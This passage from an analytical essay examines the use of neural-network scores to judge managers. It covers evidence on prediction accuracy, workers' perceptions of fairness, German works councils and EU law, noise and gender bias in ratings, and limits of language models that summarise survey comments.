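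The sensor study is now mainly of historical interest. It used data from 2018 and standard methods such as random forests, so its results are not an upper limit on what current models can do. Jebaratnam's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* summarises nine studies from 2019 to 2025 in which AI evaluation systems improved consistency, reliability and predictive accuracy.

Noisy ratings set another limit, which better models cannot remove. As the previous section reported, two supervisors' ratings of the same manager correlate at about 0.57. If the ratings agree only because both reflect true performance, even a perfect measure of performance would correlate with one supervisor's rating at only √0.57, or about 0.75. This gives defenders of scores some support, because a model may follow true performance more closely than its test results suggest. But a firm with only those ratings cannot easily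 check this.

The invented firm's network accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in managers' ratings, a correlation of 0.6. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about 20 of the 50 highest-scoring managers would also be among the 50 highest-rated. Choosing 50 managers at random would find about five, so the score is useful for a shortlist. But if the firm dismissed the 50 lowest-scoring managers, about 30 of them would not be among the 50 lowest-rated. Most of those 30 would still have below-average ratings, though few employers would consider that enough reason to dismiss them.

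### Human appraisal also predicts

Supervisors make predictions too, such as the "potential" ratings at the retail chain in the previous section, which were biased against women. The top-50 lists of two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.57 would also overlap slightly less than those from the network and the survey. If weak prediction rules out model scores, it seems to rule out much ordinary appraisal as well.

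Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They reply in part that people who decide case by case can also argue about what is fair, while a model applies one fixed idea of fairness to everyone. That argument holds for a panel that discusses its cases, but less well for a single manager filling in a form.

Wang and colleagues also suggest alternatives. An employer can return to simple published rules, such as a minimum period of service, or use a short formula that people can work out by hand. Across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas have been about as accurate as machine learning. An employer can also hold a partial lottery, drawing at random among the people who meet a minimum standard. In the invented firm, where 0.01 points separated the managers in 50th and 51st place, an employer using a lottery would at least be admitting how little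 that difference means. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit every decision, and give bail as an exception. Dismissal for poor performance is probably another.

"Against Predictive Optimization" argues for a presumption against these systems rather than a ban. Developers or employers would have to show that a system avoids the seven problems, instead of critics having to prove harm each time. The paper allows private firms more latitude than governments, and asks for more justification when the consequences are severe, when people have little choice about who judges them, and when a decision imposes a burden instead of granting an opportunity. By these standards, dismissal needs a much stronger justification than promotion. A job applicant can try another company, but an employee usually has only one employer. The argument about weak prediction is therefore convincing against dismissing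 people by score, but fairly weak against using a score to draw up a promotion shortlist that people then examine.

### When the score is right

Even if the network's predictions were always correct, dismissing a manager because she is predicted to perform badly next year would punish her for something that has not happened. The prediction may also reflect matters outside her control. Wang and colleagues cite research by Hardt and Kim in which models in many fields were hardly more accurate than baselines that used only a person's circumstances. A manager could lose her job largely because of the department she joined. This objection has less force for promotion, because any employer has to guess how someone will do in a job they have never held.

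Critics also object that scoring reduces people to numbers. *This (AI)n't fair* (Köchling, Wehner and Ruhle, 2024) cites research, including Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in which people considered promotion and bonus decisions by AI less fair than those by humans. One explanation is that employees think an algorithm uses only numerical data and cannot take account of personal and social qualities such as leadership.

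CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* describes three online experiments by Choi, Shin and Kim with nearly 700 participants. Participants imagined that either an AI system or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. In all three experiments, they reacted worse to the AI. They felt less committed to the company, were more inclined to leave and had a stronger desire to retaliate. The researchers attribute this to "organisational dehumanisation", the feeling of being just a component of the organisation. The reaction was stronger when the imagined company had a cooperative, family-like culture, and weaker when it put results first.

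Köchling and colleagues at the University of Düsseldorf also tested AI in a supporting role. They gave 280 German workers a description of how an invented company chose people for a career development programme. Depending on the version, the decision came from a committee alone, a committee with an AI evaluation, or the AI alone. The researchers also varied whether the evaluation used only internal records, such as working hours and absences, or social media as well. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no effect.

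| Change to the process | Perceived fairness | Satisfaction with the process | Sense of intrusion on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supports the committee | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| AI decides alone | −0.27 | −0.32 | +0.28 |
| Social media data added | −0.23 | −0.15 | +0.30 |

Keeping people in charge reduced the loss of perceived fairness by only about half. This is a problem for the moderate proposal in the previous section, which gives the score to a human panel as extra evidence. Choi expects the harm to be much smaller if AI has only limited input into the final decision, but the Düsseldorf results suggest that some of it would remain.

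Using social media data reduced perceived fairness almost as much as letting the AI decide alone, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of using the data depended on who made the decision. So people are partly objecting to the employer's use of private information, and an employer can stop using it and still score people.

All these participants reacted to imagined situations. In a pilot study for the Düsseldorf experiment, 175 students rated the scenarios' realism at an average of 4.64 out of 7, an adequate but not high score. People who say they would leave a company often stay because they need the income. The comparison may also make human decision-makers look better than they are. An employee with a biased supervisor might prefer an algorithm to that supervisor, even if she would trust a committee more than either.

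Reactions could also change as people get used to the software. Participants in the Düsseldorf study who liked new technology considered the process fairer, but liking technology is not the same as having been scored at work for years. With long experience of the system, employees could feel reassured or notice more of its mistakes.

Evidence from real workplaces would help, but it can be hard to interpret. Riso and colleagues point out that platform workers typically expect close supervision by algorithms, while employees in conventional jobs may find that continuous monitoring erodes the privacy and due process they are used to. Even if monitored workers report more strain than others, monitoring may not be the cause, because employers may monitor most closely the jobs that were already the most stressful.

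In the nine studies that Jebaratnam summarises, greater accuracy did not by itself make employees trust a system or consider it fair. Their views depended more on whether they could understand and question an evaluation, whether the data related to their job, and whether they had a say in how the employer designed and introduced the system. If that is right, part of the harm comes from how employers impose scores, and they could reduce that harm without giving up prediction.

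## The case for joint control by workers

Unions and many labour lawyers want workers' representatives to bargain over what a scoring system predicts, which inputs it uses and how its scores are used, before the employer buys the software. They argue that these choices determine most of the system's effects on people, so the main question is who controls it. They want more than consultation, since a firm could ask employees for comments and then do as it pleased.

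The argument holds even if the scores are accurate. If a network could reliably predict which employees would stay without a pay rise, unions would have even more reason to bargain over its use.

### Unequal knowledge

In the invented firm, management can see the inputs and scores of all 500 managers, while a manager in 60th place sees at most her own. If the network marks down part-time managers, she cannot find out, because the pattern shows only when many managers' scores are compared. The imbalance also affects pay. A firm that can predict who might leave, as the retail chain in Benson and colleagues' study tried to do, can save its pay rises for those people. An employee who asks for a rise does not know what the firm has predicted about her.

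Employers have always known more than their workers, but the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024) describes the gap as much wider where AI manages the work. It adds that workers find it very hard to organise when they cannot see or understand the system that manages them.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which brings together national unions, cites a Eurobarometer poll in its reply to a European Commission consultation (ETUC, 2026). In the poll, 62 per cent of workers knew that their employer used digital technologies to manage their activities, but only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation, 12 per cent had access to their personal data and 6 per cent had access to the results of the automated analysis. The poll covered digital technologies in general, so many of these workers probably had no score to see.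 In the same poll, 67 per cent thought that AI and algorithmic management helped them work faster and better, and 77 per cent wanted workers' representatives involved in designing and using it.

Individual legal rights do little to correct the imbalance if people are afraid to use them. EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that workers are rarely in a position to challenge their employers in court or before a regulator. An employee who complains about her score still depends on the same employer for her next promotion and her reference. She also pays for the dispute herself, although everyone else the system scores benefits if she wins.

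In *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, Gaudio (2024) calls this a "justice gap" and argues that unions could narrow it by suing, which might also mobilise workers and strengthen collective bargaining. But unions have usually gone to court only when a case fitted their wider strategy, so litigation would still leave many individual grievances unheard. Atkinson and Collins would rather have rules and bargaining before an employer introduces a system than litigation afterwards. A court can compensate a manager for an unfair dismissal, but by then she may have been out of work for a year.

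### What privacy law leaves out

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with data-protection rules, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

Suppose the invented firm uses its network to set each manager a target equal to what the best tenth of managers achieve with similar teams. The data are accurate, the firm has a lawful reason to use them, and every manager can read her own file. A manager may still have to work 55 hours a week to meet the target. Data-protection law governs how the firm handles her data but does little to limit how much work it may expect.

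The EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. ETUC objects that the Act is mainly a product-safety law. It lets companies assess their own systems, gives labour inspectorates no role and requires employers only to inform workers when they deploy such a system. ETUC also complains that a separate directive may now give ride-hailing drivers and other platform workers stronger protection from algorithms than employees have, although platform workers usually have fewer rights.

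Some of the software falls outside the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the OECD's employer survey that 67 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of European firms use software to sanction workers, and that most of these tools are not AI. This gap in coverage matters less for neural networks, which clearly count as AI, and the argument about targets applies fully to them.

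*Algorithmic management and collective bargaining* (De Stefano and Taes, 2022) concludes that collective bargaining is the most suitable instrument for regulating these systems, and that EU initiatives had not given it enough weight. Aloisi and De Stefano distinguish bargaining sharply from consultation, since workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it. By then the vendor has usually fixed the inputs and the label, and the firm would have to pay for changes.

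*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, points out that when firms in the OECD survey say they consult workers, the people they consult are mainly managers. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that workers' representatives in British call centres often hear of a tool only after the employer has decided to adopt it.

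European unions want the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law on working conditions, to give workers a say over AI at work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asks for consultation before deployment, access to relevant data for workers' representatives, a right for workers to challenge and overrule automated decisions, and a share of any productivity gains. It also wants companies to set up a body where workers and management discuss the introduction of AI. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Finnish unions, also calls for workers to have a say before new technology arrives.

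The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU and includes both employers and unions, adopted an opinion on the subject in March 2026. EESC (2026) offers a roadmap for AI intended to strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs while keeping Europe competitive. Employers and unions can both support those aims and still disagree about who should make the final decision on a scoring tool.

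### What a German works council can block

Germany has had a form of joint control for decades. Employees in any establishment with five or more staff may elect a works council, an in-house body separate from the unions. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for heads of human resources, stresses that German "co-determination" means a veto, not a right to be consulted. The Works Constitution Act gives the council different powers at different stages.

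| What the employer wants to do | What the works council can do |
|---|---|
| Plan the use of AI | Demand information and discussion in good time |
| Introduce software that can monitor conduct or performance | Withhold consent |
| Adopt general principles for assessing staff | Withhold consent |
| Adopt guidelines for choosing whom to transfer, regrade or dismiss, even if AI draws them up | Withhold consent |
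| Dismiss an individual | Give its view first, usually without being able to stop the dismissal |

The veto stops the employer from acting alone, but the tool may still be adopted. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides the matter. The Act excludes senior executives, such as those who can hire and fire on their own authority. Most of the invented firm's 500 managers, who run teams of eight, would probably be covered.

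A works council rarely includes anyone who can examine a neural network. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. The two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee. The right to an expert depends on the software being AI, so an employer can save money by arguing that a product is ordinary software. The council's veto over monitoring software applies in either case.

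Disagreements over what counts as AI are fairly common. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 440 German companies with works councils in 2025 and interviewed council members at 233 of them. Of these members, 28 per cent said they disagreed with management about the definition of AI, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. Only 17 per cent of councils had used their right to an expert.

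The survey also found that legal rights do not guarantee influence. Although 53 per cent of councils took part in introducing new technology, only 35 per cent took part in planning it, which is when firms make the main design choices. About half reported no involvement in planning, introduction or oversight. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call these workplaces "conflict-ridden", because councils there have to fight for rights they already have by law. Typical disputes concern the length of pilot projects, the use of outside experts, performance monitoring and data handling. Firms can use a long pilot to install a system without an agreement.

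At companies that use AI, the share of council members who said management had told them enough to understand it rose from 25 to 37 per cent in a year. Most members are still negotiating over AI without thinking they have been told enough to understand it.

### What an agreement on a scoring tool contains

When the employer and the council agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies to the employees the council represents. Four companies in the 2024 survey had a works agreement specifically about AI, compared with 31 in the 2025 survey. Part of that rise could be due to differences between the samples, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies surveyed in both years.

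Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, has negotiated agreements on digital technology with its works council since 2016. Management has to consult the council before buying new technology and set out its digital plans for the next two years.

Tsai, in *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, sketches what "co-governed" appraisal might look like. The two sides would agree on the data in bargaining, limit the use of results for discipline and give employees a way to bring grievances. This is a proposal and not a description of a working system. In the invented firm, an agreement along these lines could have the following terms:

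- The network predicts the average survey rating. The firm cannot switch to past promotions, or any other label, without new talks.
- Staff turnover, project results and past appraisals are allowed as inputs. Message and meeting records are not, because they can reveal caring duties.
- Promotion panels see the scores, but nobody may use them for dismissals, warnings or pay cuts.
- Each manager gets her score and her inputs a month before the panel meets, and the firm corrects any errors she finds.
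- Every year the council receives average scores by sex, age group and working hours.
- The agreement expires after two years.

The council could negotiate all of this without knowing how training adjusts a network's weights, but it would need an expert to check whether the firm had removed the message records, or whether the network predicts well enough to be worth using.

The yearly figures would also let the council see patterns that employees cannot find by exercising their individual rights. A single table would show that part-time managers score lower, which the manager in 60th place could never have discovered from her own file.

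### The OECD experiment

Unions often cite an experiment in three German manufacturing firms as evidence that workers' influence need not reduce productivity. In *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, Milanez had workers take part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation could affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works-council representatives then had to find a version they could all accept.

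The participants agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved job quality. Aloisi and De Stefano's article reports as a finding that consultation preserved the gains while improving jobs, but the OECD's own summary presents this only as the participants' opinion. The OECD also calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

Even a larger version of this experiment would leave part of the union case untested. It examined consultation, while unions want bargaining. The managers came from firms with works councils, where they are used to needing consent, and managers who can ignore workers' views might concede less. It was also a simulation, and nobody's promotion depended on it. Still, the experiment shows that the two sides can sometimes find a design that both prefer, which is a good reason to hold the discussion before buying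 a system.

Other evidence points the same way but is no more conclusive. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers, and TUAC cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found a link between works-council involvement and employees' acceptance of AI. But firms that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, which could partly explain these findings.

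### The employers' reply

Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, generally oppose new EU rules on algorithmic management. They argue that existing law is enough because employers already have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act, equality law, health and safety law and a directive on informing and consulting employees. The Commission gave this argument some support in its consultation document, where it called the AI Act and the GDPR a "comprehensive framework" for digital technology at work. However, ETUC reports that the Commission also accepts that the two laws cover these systems only partly.

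Timing strengthens the employers' case. According to Pannini and Benassi, the AI Act's requirement for human oversight of algorithmic management will not apply until December 2027. It seems early to call a law inadequate before it takes effect. ETUC itself says that nobody should change the AI Act and the GDPR before they have been properly implemented and evaluated. Its aim is to stop the Commission from weakening them, but an employer could use the same reasoning against adding to them. This objection does not answer the point about unreasonable targets, because a data-protection law would not regulate workload even if it were better enforced.

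Employers also argue that more rules would slow the adoption of useful tools, especially in smaller firms without legal departments, and that consultation adds further delay. Vendors of language models release new versions every few months, so if each one needed fresh consent, a firm could spend much of its time negotiating over outdated software. Delay can also hurt workers. If a better score had been available to the retail chain, supervisors would have continued to underrate women's potential for as long as the talks lasted.

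The German survey suggests that works councils do not prevent companies from adopting AI. All the companies surveyed had works councils, and the share regularly using at least one AI application still rose from 50 to 62 per cent in a year. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether adoption would have been faster without the councils. Twenty-one companies had dropped an AI application in human resources after a pilot. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think companies often expected too much of the technology, so some firms might have lost little by waiting.

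The length of the delay probably depends on the firm's works council. Stettes (2024), in *Transformation und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*, a study from a business-funded German institute, stresses that works councils differ, including in how willing they appear to cooperate. A council could hold up a harmless tool to win a concession on something else. An agreement can limit the delay by letting routine updates through and reopening talks only when the firm changes the label, the inputs or the uses.

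A more basic difficulty is that many workers have nobody to bargain for them. Cazes notes that union membership and collective agreement coverage have fallen in many OECD countries. A right to bargain over scores would help little in a firm with no union or works council, unless the law also made it easier to set one up.

Scoring managers raises a further problem, because managers and their teams do not always want the same thing. In the invented firm, each manager's label comes from eight team members. They might welcome a system that gives their opinion of the manager more weight, while managers might prefer one based on project results. If all 4,000 team members and 500 managers vote for the same works council, the managers are outnumbered eight to one.

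## Whether survey ratings and team results measure good management

Even if an employer and a works council agree on every term of a scoring system, its label may be a poor measure of good management. Survey ratings vary by chance, raters may be prejudiced or answer tactically, and a team's results depend on many things besides its manager.

### How much eight answers can tell

Suppose each manager in the invented firm has a true average, meaning the rating that hundreds of people in the team's position would give on average. Suppose these true averages have a variance of 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that single answers within a team have a variance of 1. The average of n answers then contains chance variation of 1/n, and its reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between managers, is

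reliability = 0.09 / (0.09 + 1/n).

| Answers per manager | Reliability | Typical chance error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 44 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

With eight answers per manager, chance accounts for about 58% of the variation in ratings. If a manager's rating is half a point above average, the best estimate of her true advantage is therefore 0.21 points (0.42 × 0.5). If the firm promoted the 50 managers with the highest ratings, about 21 of them would be among the 50 best, assuming that true differences and chance errors both follow bell curves. If only half of each team answered, the number would fall to 16 or 17. Managers of small teams would also appear too often at both the top and bottom of the list, because their average ratings vary more by chance.

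The firm could average two years of surveys to get 16 answers, but this helps less if the same people answer both times and still hold a grudge.

A network trained on the ratings can partly average out these chance errors, but they still limit how well it can predict ratings in a test. On these figures the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.46, close to the 0.5 assumed earlier. A network that predicted every manager's true average exactly would account for only 42 per cent of the variation in ratings. The invented firm's network accounts for 36 per cent, so it would account for about six-sevenths of the variation that comes from real differences between managers.

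That would be a remarkable success, but the firm should be wary of it. A test on 100 managers is imprecise, and the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 21 and 51 per cent. Some inputs may also predict errors in the survey ratings. If head office cancels a project, the team may be in a bad mood when it fills in the survey, and the cancellation will also appear in the project records. Part of the network's measured accuracy would then come from predicting the team's mood.

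Real surveys seem to be about as noisy as the invented one. *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (Hoffman and Tadelis, 2018) studied a large American high-tech firm where managers had about nine employees each. A manager who scored 10 points higher than another on a 100-point scale in one year's survey scored only 3.7 points higher on average in the next. If managers did not change between surveys and each year's errors were independent, that ratio of 0.37 would be the survey's reliability.

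### Bias that more answers do not remove

Averaging ratings from more people does not remove a prejudice that many of them share. *Do Workers Discriminate against Female Bosses?* (Abel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 2,700 American workers transcribed receipts through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Abel randomly assigned each worker a fictitious manager with a male or female name. Partway through, 60 per cent of the workers got a message from their manager, which praised those who had performed above average and criticised the others. The wording was the same for male and female managers.

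Criticism from a woman reduced job satisfaction by 70 per cent more than criticism from a man, and it doubled the share of workers who did not want to work for the firm again. Both women and men reacted this way, but workers in their twenties did not show this effect. Criticism did not change how hard people worked, whether it came from a woman or a man.

Abel measured workers' feelings about the job, not their ratings of the manager, and the workers never met their managers. Still, an employee who feels worse about a job after a female manager criticises their work will probably rate her lower too.

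Abel and Buchman (2020), in *The Effect of Manager Gender and Performance Feedback*, used the same design with online workers in India but found no difference between male and female managers. An employer therefore cannot correct for this bias by adding a standard amount to every woman's rating. In the Indian experiment, criticism also made workers' attitudes somewhat worse but increased their effort, so a survey label could penalise managers of either gender for feedback that works.

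University teaching provides better evidence on ratings, because students regularly rate the people in charge of them. *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, 2018) analysed 19,952 evaluations at a university that randomly assigned students to instructors. Students with female instructors got the same grades and studied for as long as those with male instructors, but rated their instructors lower. Male students accounted for most of the difference, which was larger in mathematical courses and especially large for junior female instructors.

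Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, in *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, used a similar natural experiment, in which first-year students could not choose their section instructors, and reached the conclusion in their title. Meta-analyses, however, find mixed evidence of gender bias, according to the review *Evaluating Student Evaluations of Teaching*, and one from 2012 called student ratings "largely free from gender bias". The review considers the meta-analyses inadequate on this point because they have to leave out experiments and written comments that do not fit a common format. I would give more weight to the studies with random allocation, since they rule out the possibility that men and women taught different kinds of students.

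A small bias in ratings matters a lot near a cut-off. Suppose half of the invented firm's managers are women, and teams rate them 0.1 points lower than men who manage equally well. If the firm promoted the top tenth by rating, it would promote about 12 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women.

The size of the bias also depends on who is in the team. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, compared how each student rated male and female instructors. Bias varied substantially between students, and the mix of students put women at a disadvantage in some courses and men in others. They propose a statistical correction based on each student's record as a rater. A firm could try this, but most employees have rated only one or two managers, and the firm would have to link each person's answers over the years. Staff who knew their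 answers were linked might answer less freely.

### Answers when careers depend on them

In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied 7,778 ratings from a Chinese professional-services firm with 153 employees. Everyone rated everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. Employees at the same level were rivals, because to qualify for promotion they needed a rating in the top half of that level. They also had to meet objective requirements such as attendance, length of service and project experience.

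Raters of a different rank scored people who met the objective requirements 0.17 points higher than people who did not, while rivals scored the qualified people 0.33 points lower than the unqualified. Most of the distortion came from generosity to unqualified colleagues, who received 0.44 points more from rivals than from other raters. Qualified colleagues received only 0.06 points less, although the researchers describe the pattern as marking down qualified competitors. Whether rivals raise the weak candidates or mark down the strong ones makes little difference in a ranking, because raising the weak pushes the strong down.

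Tactical voting is the obvious explanation, but people of the same rank may also see different sides of a colleague's work than people of other ranks do. Either way, the effect on overall ratings at this firm was probably limited, because they had a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings from people of other ranks alone.

Team members do not usually compete with their manager, so they have different reasons to distort their answers. They may want to keep a lenient boss, get rid of a strict one, or help an unpopular one get promoted elsewhere. If two of eight team members honestly think "3" but write "5", the average rises by half a point, more than the 0.3-point standard deviation of true differences between managers. Managers also have reasons to influence the ratings, and may put off a difficult conversation until after the survey.

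The best experiment on how stakes change ratings is Brown's (2026) study of managers rating their staff, *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*. Brown randomly decided whether managers' evaluations would affect pay for 2,000 teachers at 150 schools in Pakistan. When the evaluation served only as feedback, men and women with the same measured performance got nearly the same scores. When it determined the raise, women's raises were about 20 per cent lower than men's. Follow-up questions suggested that managers favoured teachers whose spouse did not work, most of whom were men. So the managers knew how good the teachers were but gave different ratings when pay depended on them. The gap was less than half as large among managers whom Brown required to observe teachers more often.

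There seems to be no comparable experiment on staff who rate their managers, but their answers would probably change if the ratings had consequences for the manager. An employee who has been honest about a mediocre but kind boss will hesitate to give a low rating once it could get the boss fired.

A survey is probably most informative while nothing depends on it, so employers face a choice between using it to judge managers and keeping it informative. A neural network can partly solve this problem. The firm can train it on answers from years when the survey had no consequences, then score managers from other inputs, so that no team can raise its own manager's score by answering tactically. This advantage lasts until the firm retrains the network on newer answers, and a test on the old data would not reveal the change.

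### A survey that predicted who would stay

Hoffman and Tadelis's study of the high-tech firm is the best evidence that staff surveys measure something about management. It covered more than 1,000 managers and 10,000 employees over 27 months within 2011–2015. Employees said whether they agreed with six statements about their manager, such as that they could trust the manager or that the manager gave continuous coaching. A manager's score was the average share of employees who agreed.

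The survey conditions were unusually good. About 95 per cent of employees responded. An outside company ran the survey and kept individual answers from the employer. Managers saw only combined results, and only if at least three people had answered in the first year, or five in the second.

Hoffman and Tadelis dealt with chance errors by using one year's survey to correct the other. Write m for a manager's real skill with people and u₁ and u₂ for the errors in the two surveys, so that the scores are m₁ = m + u₁ and m₂ = m + u₂. If y is an outcome such as departures from the team, and each extra unit of m changes y by β, an ordinary comparison of y with m₁ gives roughly β multiplied by the reliability, which is far too small. The corrected estimate is

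β = cov(y, m₂) / cov(m₁, m₂),

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. If the errors in the two years are unrelated to each other and to y, the errors drop out of both covariances. A passing bad mood in the first survey, for instance, is unlikely to affect the second.

With the correction, a manager whose score was one standard deviation higher lost 35 per cent fewer employees, compared with 11 per cent without it.

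| Outcome | Change for a manager one standard deviation better |
|---|---|
| Employees who leave | 35% fewer |
| Employees' performance ratings | 0.09 standard deviations higher, but not in all analyses |
| Employees' salary growth and promotions | No clear change |
| Employees' patent applications | No clear change |
| Manager's own performance rating | 0.40 standard deviations higher |
| Manager's own chance of promotion | 0.67 percentage points higher a month, from about 1.5 |

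Some managers may have had pleasant projects that made people both stay and give good ratings. To check, the researchers looked at employees who joined after the first survey and so had not contributed to the manager's earlier score. The estimated reduction in departures was 38 per cent, though with so few people it just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Comparisons based on managers who moved to another location or function also gave reductions at least as large as the main estimate. The reduction was proportionally larger for departures the firm regretted than for resignations it did not.

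I find this convincing evidence that the survey captured a real ability to keep employees, but much weaker evidence that well-rated managers get better work out of their teams. Hoffman and Tadelis point out that they could not observe most of what these employees produced and that the data may cover too short a time, so the blanks in the table do not show that good people management has no effect on output. A confidential survey is a reasonable label for an employer who wants to reduce turnover, but one who wants better products or higher sales would be relying on a link between ratings and output that this study looked for and did not reliably find.

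The correction also works only on average, across more than 1,000 managers. It shows how much the underlying skill is worth but cannot identify which managers have it, so a promotion panel would still have one noisy score for each candidate.

### Predicting a survey from the same survey

Studies of neural networks sometimes report a far better fit than any result in the previous pages. Roedenbeck and Poljsak-Rosinski (2023), in *Artificial neural network in soft HR performance management*, used an annual survey at a multinational pharmaceutical company, keeping 43,567 responses after removing incomplete and unusual ones. They trained a network with 84 units in a single hidden layer on a fifth of these responses and tested it on the rest. The inputs were nine scales made from survey questions on subjects such as pay, leadership and the immediate manager. The network predicted scales for outcomes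 including "contextual performance", which covers things like cooperation and accountability in teams.

On the test data, the network accounted for 87.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.5 per cent for linear regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. This is a real improvement in a large sample, but linear regression already accounted for most of the variation. The paper also reports that the typical error fell from 0.354 to 0.044. The two models' errors were probably on different scales, because the other figures imply that errors on a common scale would fall by only about 19 per cent.

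Both fits are high largely because the same people supplied the inputs and the label on the same occasion. Suppose a person's answer to one question is p + g and to another q + g, where p and q are unrelated opinions and g is a general mood or a habit of ticking "agree". If p, q and g vary equally, g alone gives the two answers a correlation of 0.5. Testing on held-out respondents does not reveal the problem, because each of them also answered both questions with the same mood or habit.

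In the pharmaceutical data, satisfaction with the immediate manager correlated at 0.90 with contextual performance. Some of that could be a real effect of good managers, but the performance scale included statements such as "I feel my ideas are actively considered", which is close to another question about the manager. Engagement and work-life balance also appear to have served as both inputs and outcomes. If so, the models' inputs included part of what they were meant to predict.

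Roedenbeck and Poljsak-Rosinski then used the network to search nearly two million combinations of inputs for the one with the best predicted outcomes, and concluded that the company should reduce work-life balance. But the survey inputs rose and fell together, so few real employees can have resembled most of those combinations, and the network had little basis for predicting their outcomes. This result is not a good reason for an employer to lengthen anyone's hours.

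The high-tech study avoided the problem because its data on departures came from personnel records. The invented firm could avoid it by taking survey inputs from four members of each team and the label from the other four, but this would lower the label's reliability from 0.42 to 0.26. The firm would do better to leave all survey answers out of the inputs.

### Language models that read the comments

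Surveys usually have a box for comments, and a language model can summarize or rate thousands of them. This could add information that a scale from 1 to 5 leaves out, such as why a team is unhappy. The best-known test of how well this works is PYX-Voice, which PYX Labs published in July 2026. PYX Labs is sponsored by Perceptyx, a company that sells employee-survey services.

According to Perceptyx's *AI Can Summarize Employee Feedback* (2026), PYX Labs gave seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI 84 tasks and marked their answers against criteria written by organisational psychologists. The models scored 76 to 82 per cent on numerical tasks with a clear answer, but as low as 33 per cent on tasks that involved interpreting open comments. The models did worst at combining scattered or ambiguous remarks into one conclusion, with scores from 14 to 57 per cent.

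CXM's *AI Handles Simple People Data Well* reports that the best model scored 66 per cent on the interpretive tasks. Over the 84 tasks, each model produced about two claims that went further than the data supported, and one model invented a statistic. CXM also quotes Martyn Redstone of Warden AI, who worries that a model forced to produce one neat summary will favour the most common view and play down disagreement. In a team of eight, that could hide the only comment that mentions bullying.

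Perceptyx has an interest in these results, because it argues that employers need specialised tools instead of general-purpose models. The published scores compare the models with an expert standard, not with an overworked manager skimming the comments, and newer models have come out since. I trust the ranking of tasks more than the percentages. A firm that uses such ratings as a label should still check a sample by hand, because one model's misreadings may follow a pattern, in which case they would not average out as random errors do.

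### The manager's share of a team's results

Using sales or project results as the label removes the need for raters, but those results also depend on everything else that affects a team. A manager in a growing region with four experienced salespeople will usually have higher sales than a better manager with new recruits and a shrinking market.

Managers do affect their teams' results. *What Do Managers Do?* (Benson and Shaw, 2025) reviews a study by Lazear and others of routine technology-based work where the employer could measure each worker's output. Replacing a manager from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised output by about as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. The paper also describes research at two large retailers, where the quality of managers explained a substantial share of the differences between stores. Managers there who did well on labour productivity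 also tended to do well on other measures, which supports using team results as a label. But it is hard to work out how much of one team's result is due to its manager.

Education researchers have worked on the same problem for decades with value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. A simple version is

score this year = a × score last year + b × circumstances + v + e,

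where the circumstances might include family income, v is the teacher's contribution and e is everything else. The model credits a teacher whose pupils do better than their earlier scores and circumstances would predict. School districts have used such estimates in decisions about teachers' jobs, and teachers in Houston took the matter to court.

In 2014 the American Statistical Association, the main professional body for US statisticians, published a statement on these models. The association reported that in most studies teachers account for 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores, and that most opportunities to improve quality are in the wider system. It warned that the models generally measure correlation, not causation, so an effect credited to a teacher may come from something the model leaves out. It recommended publishing the estimates with their margins of error, and cautioned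 that ranking teachers by them could make education worse.

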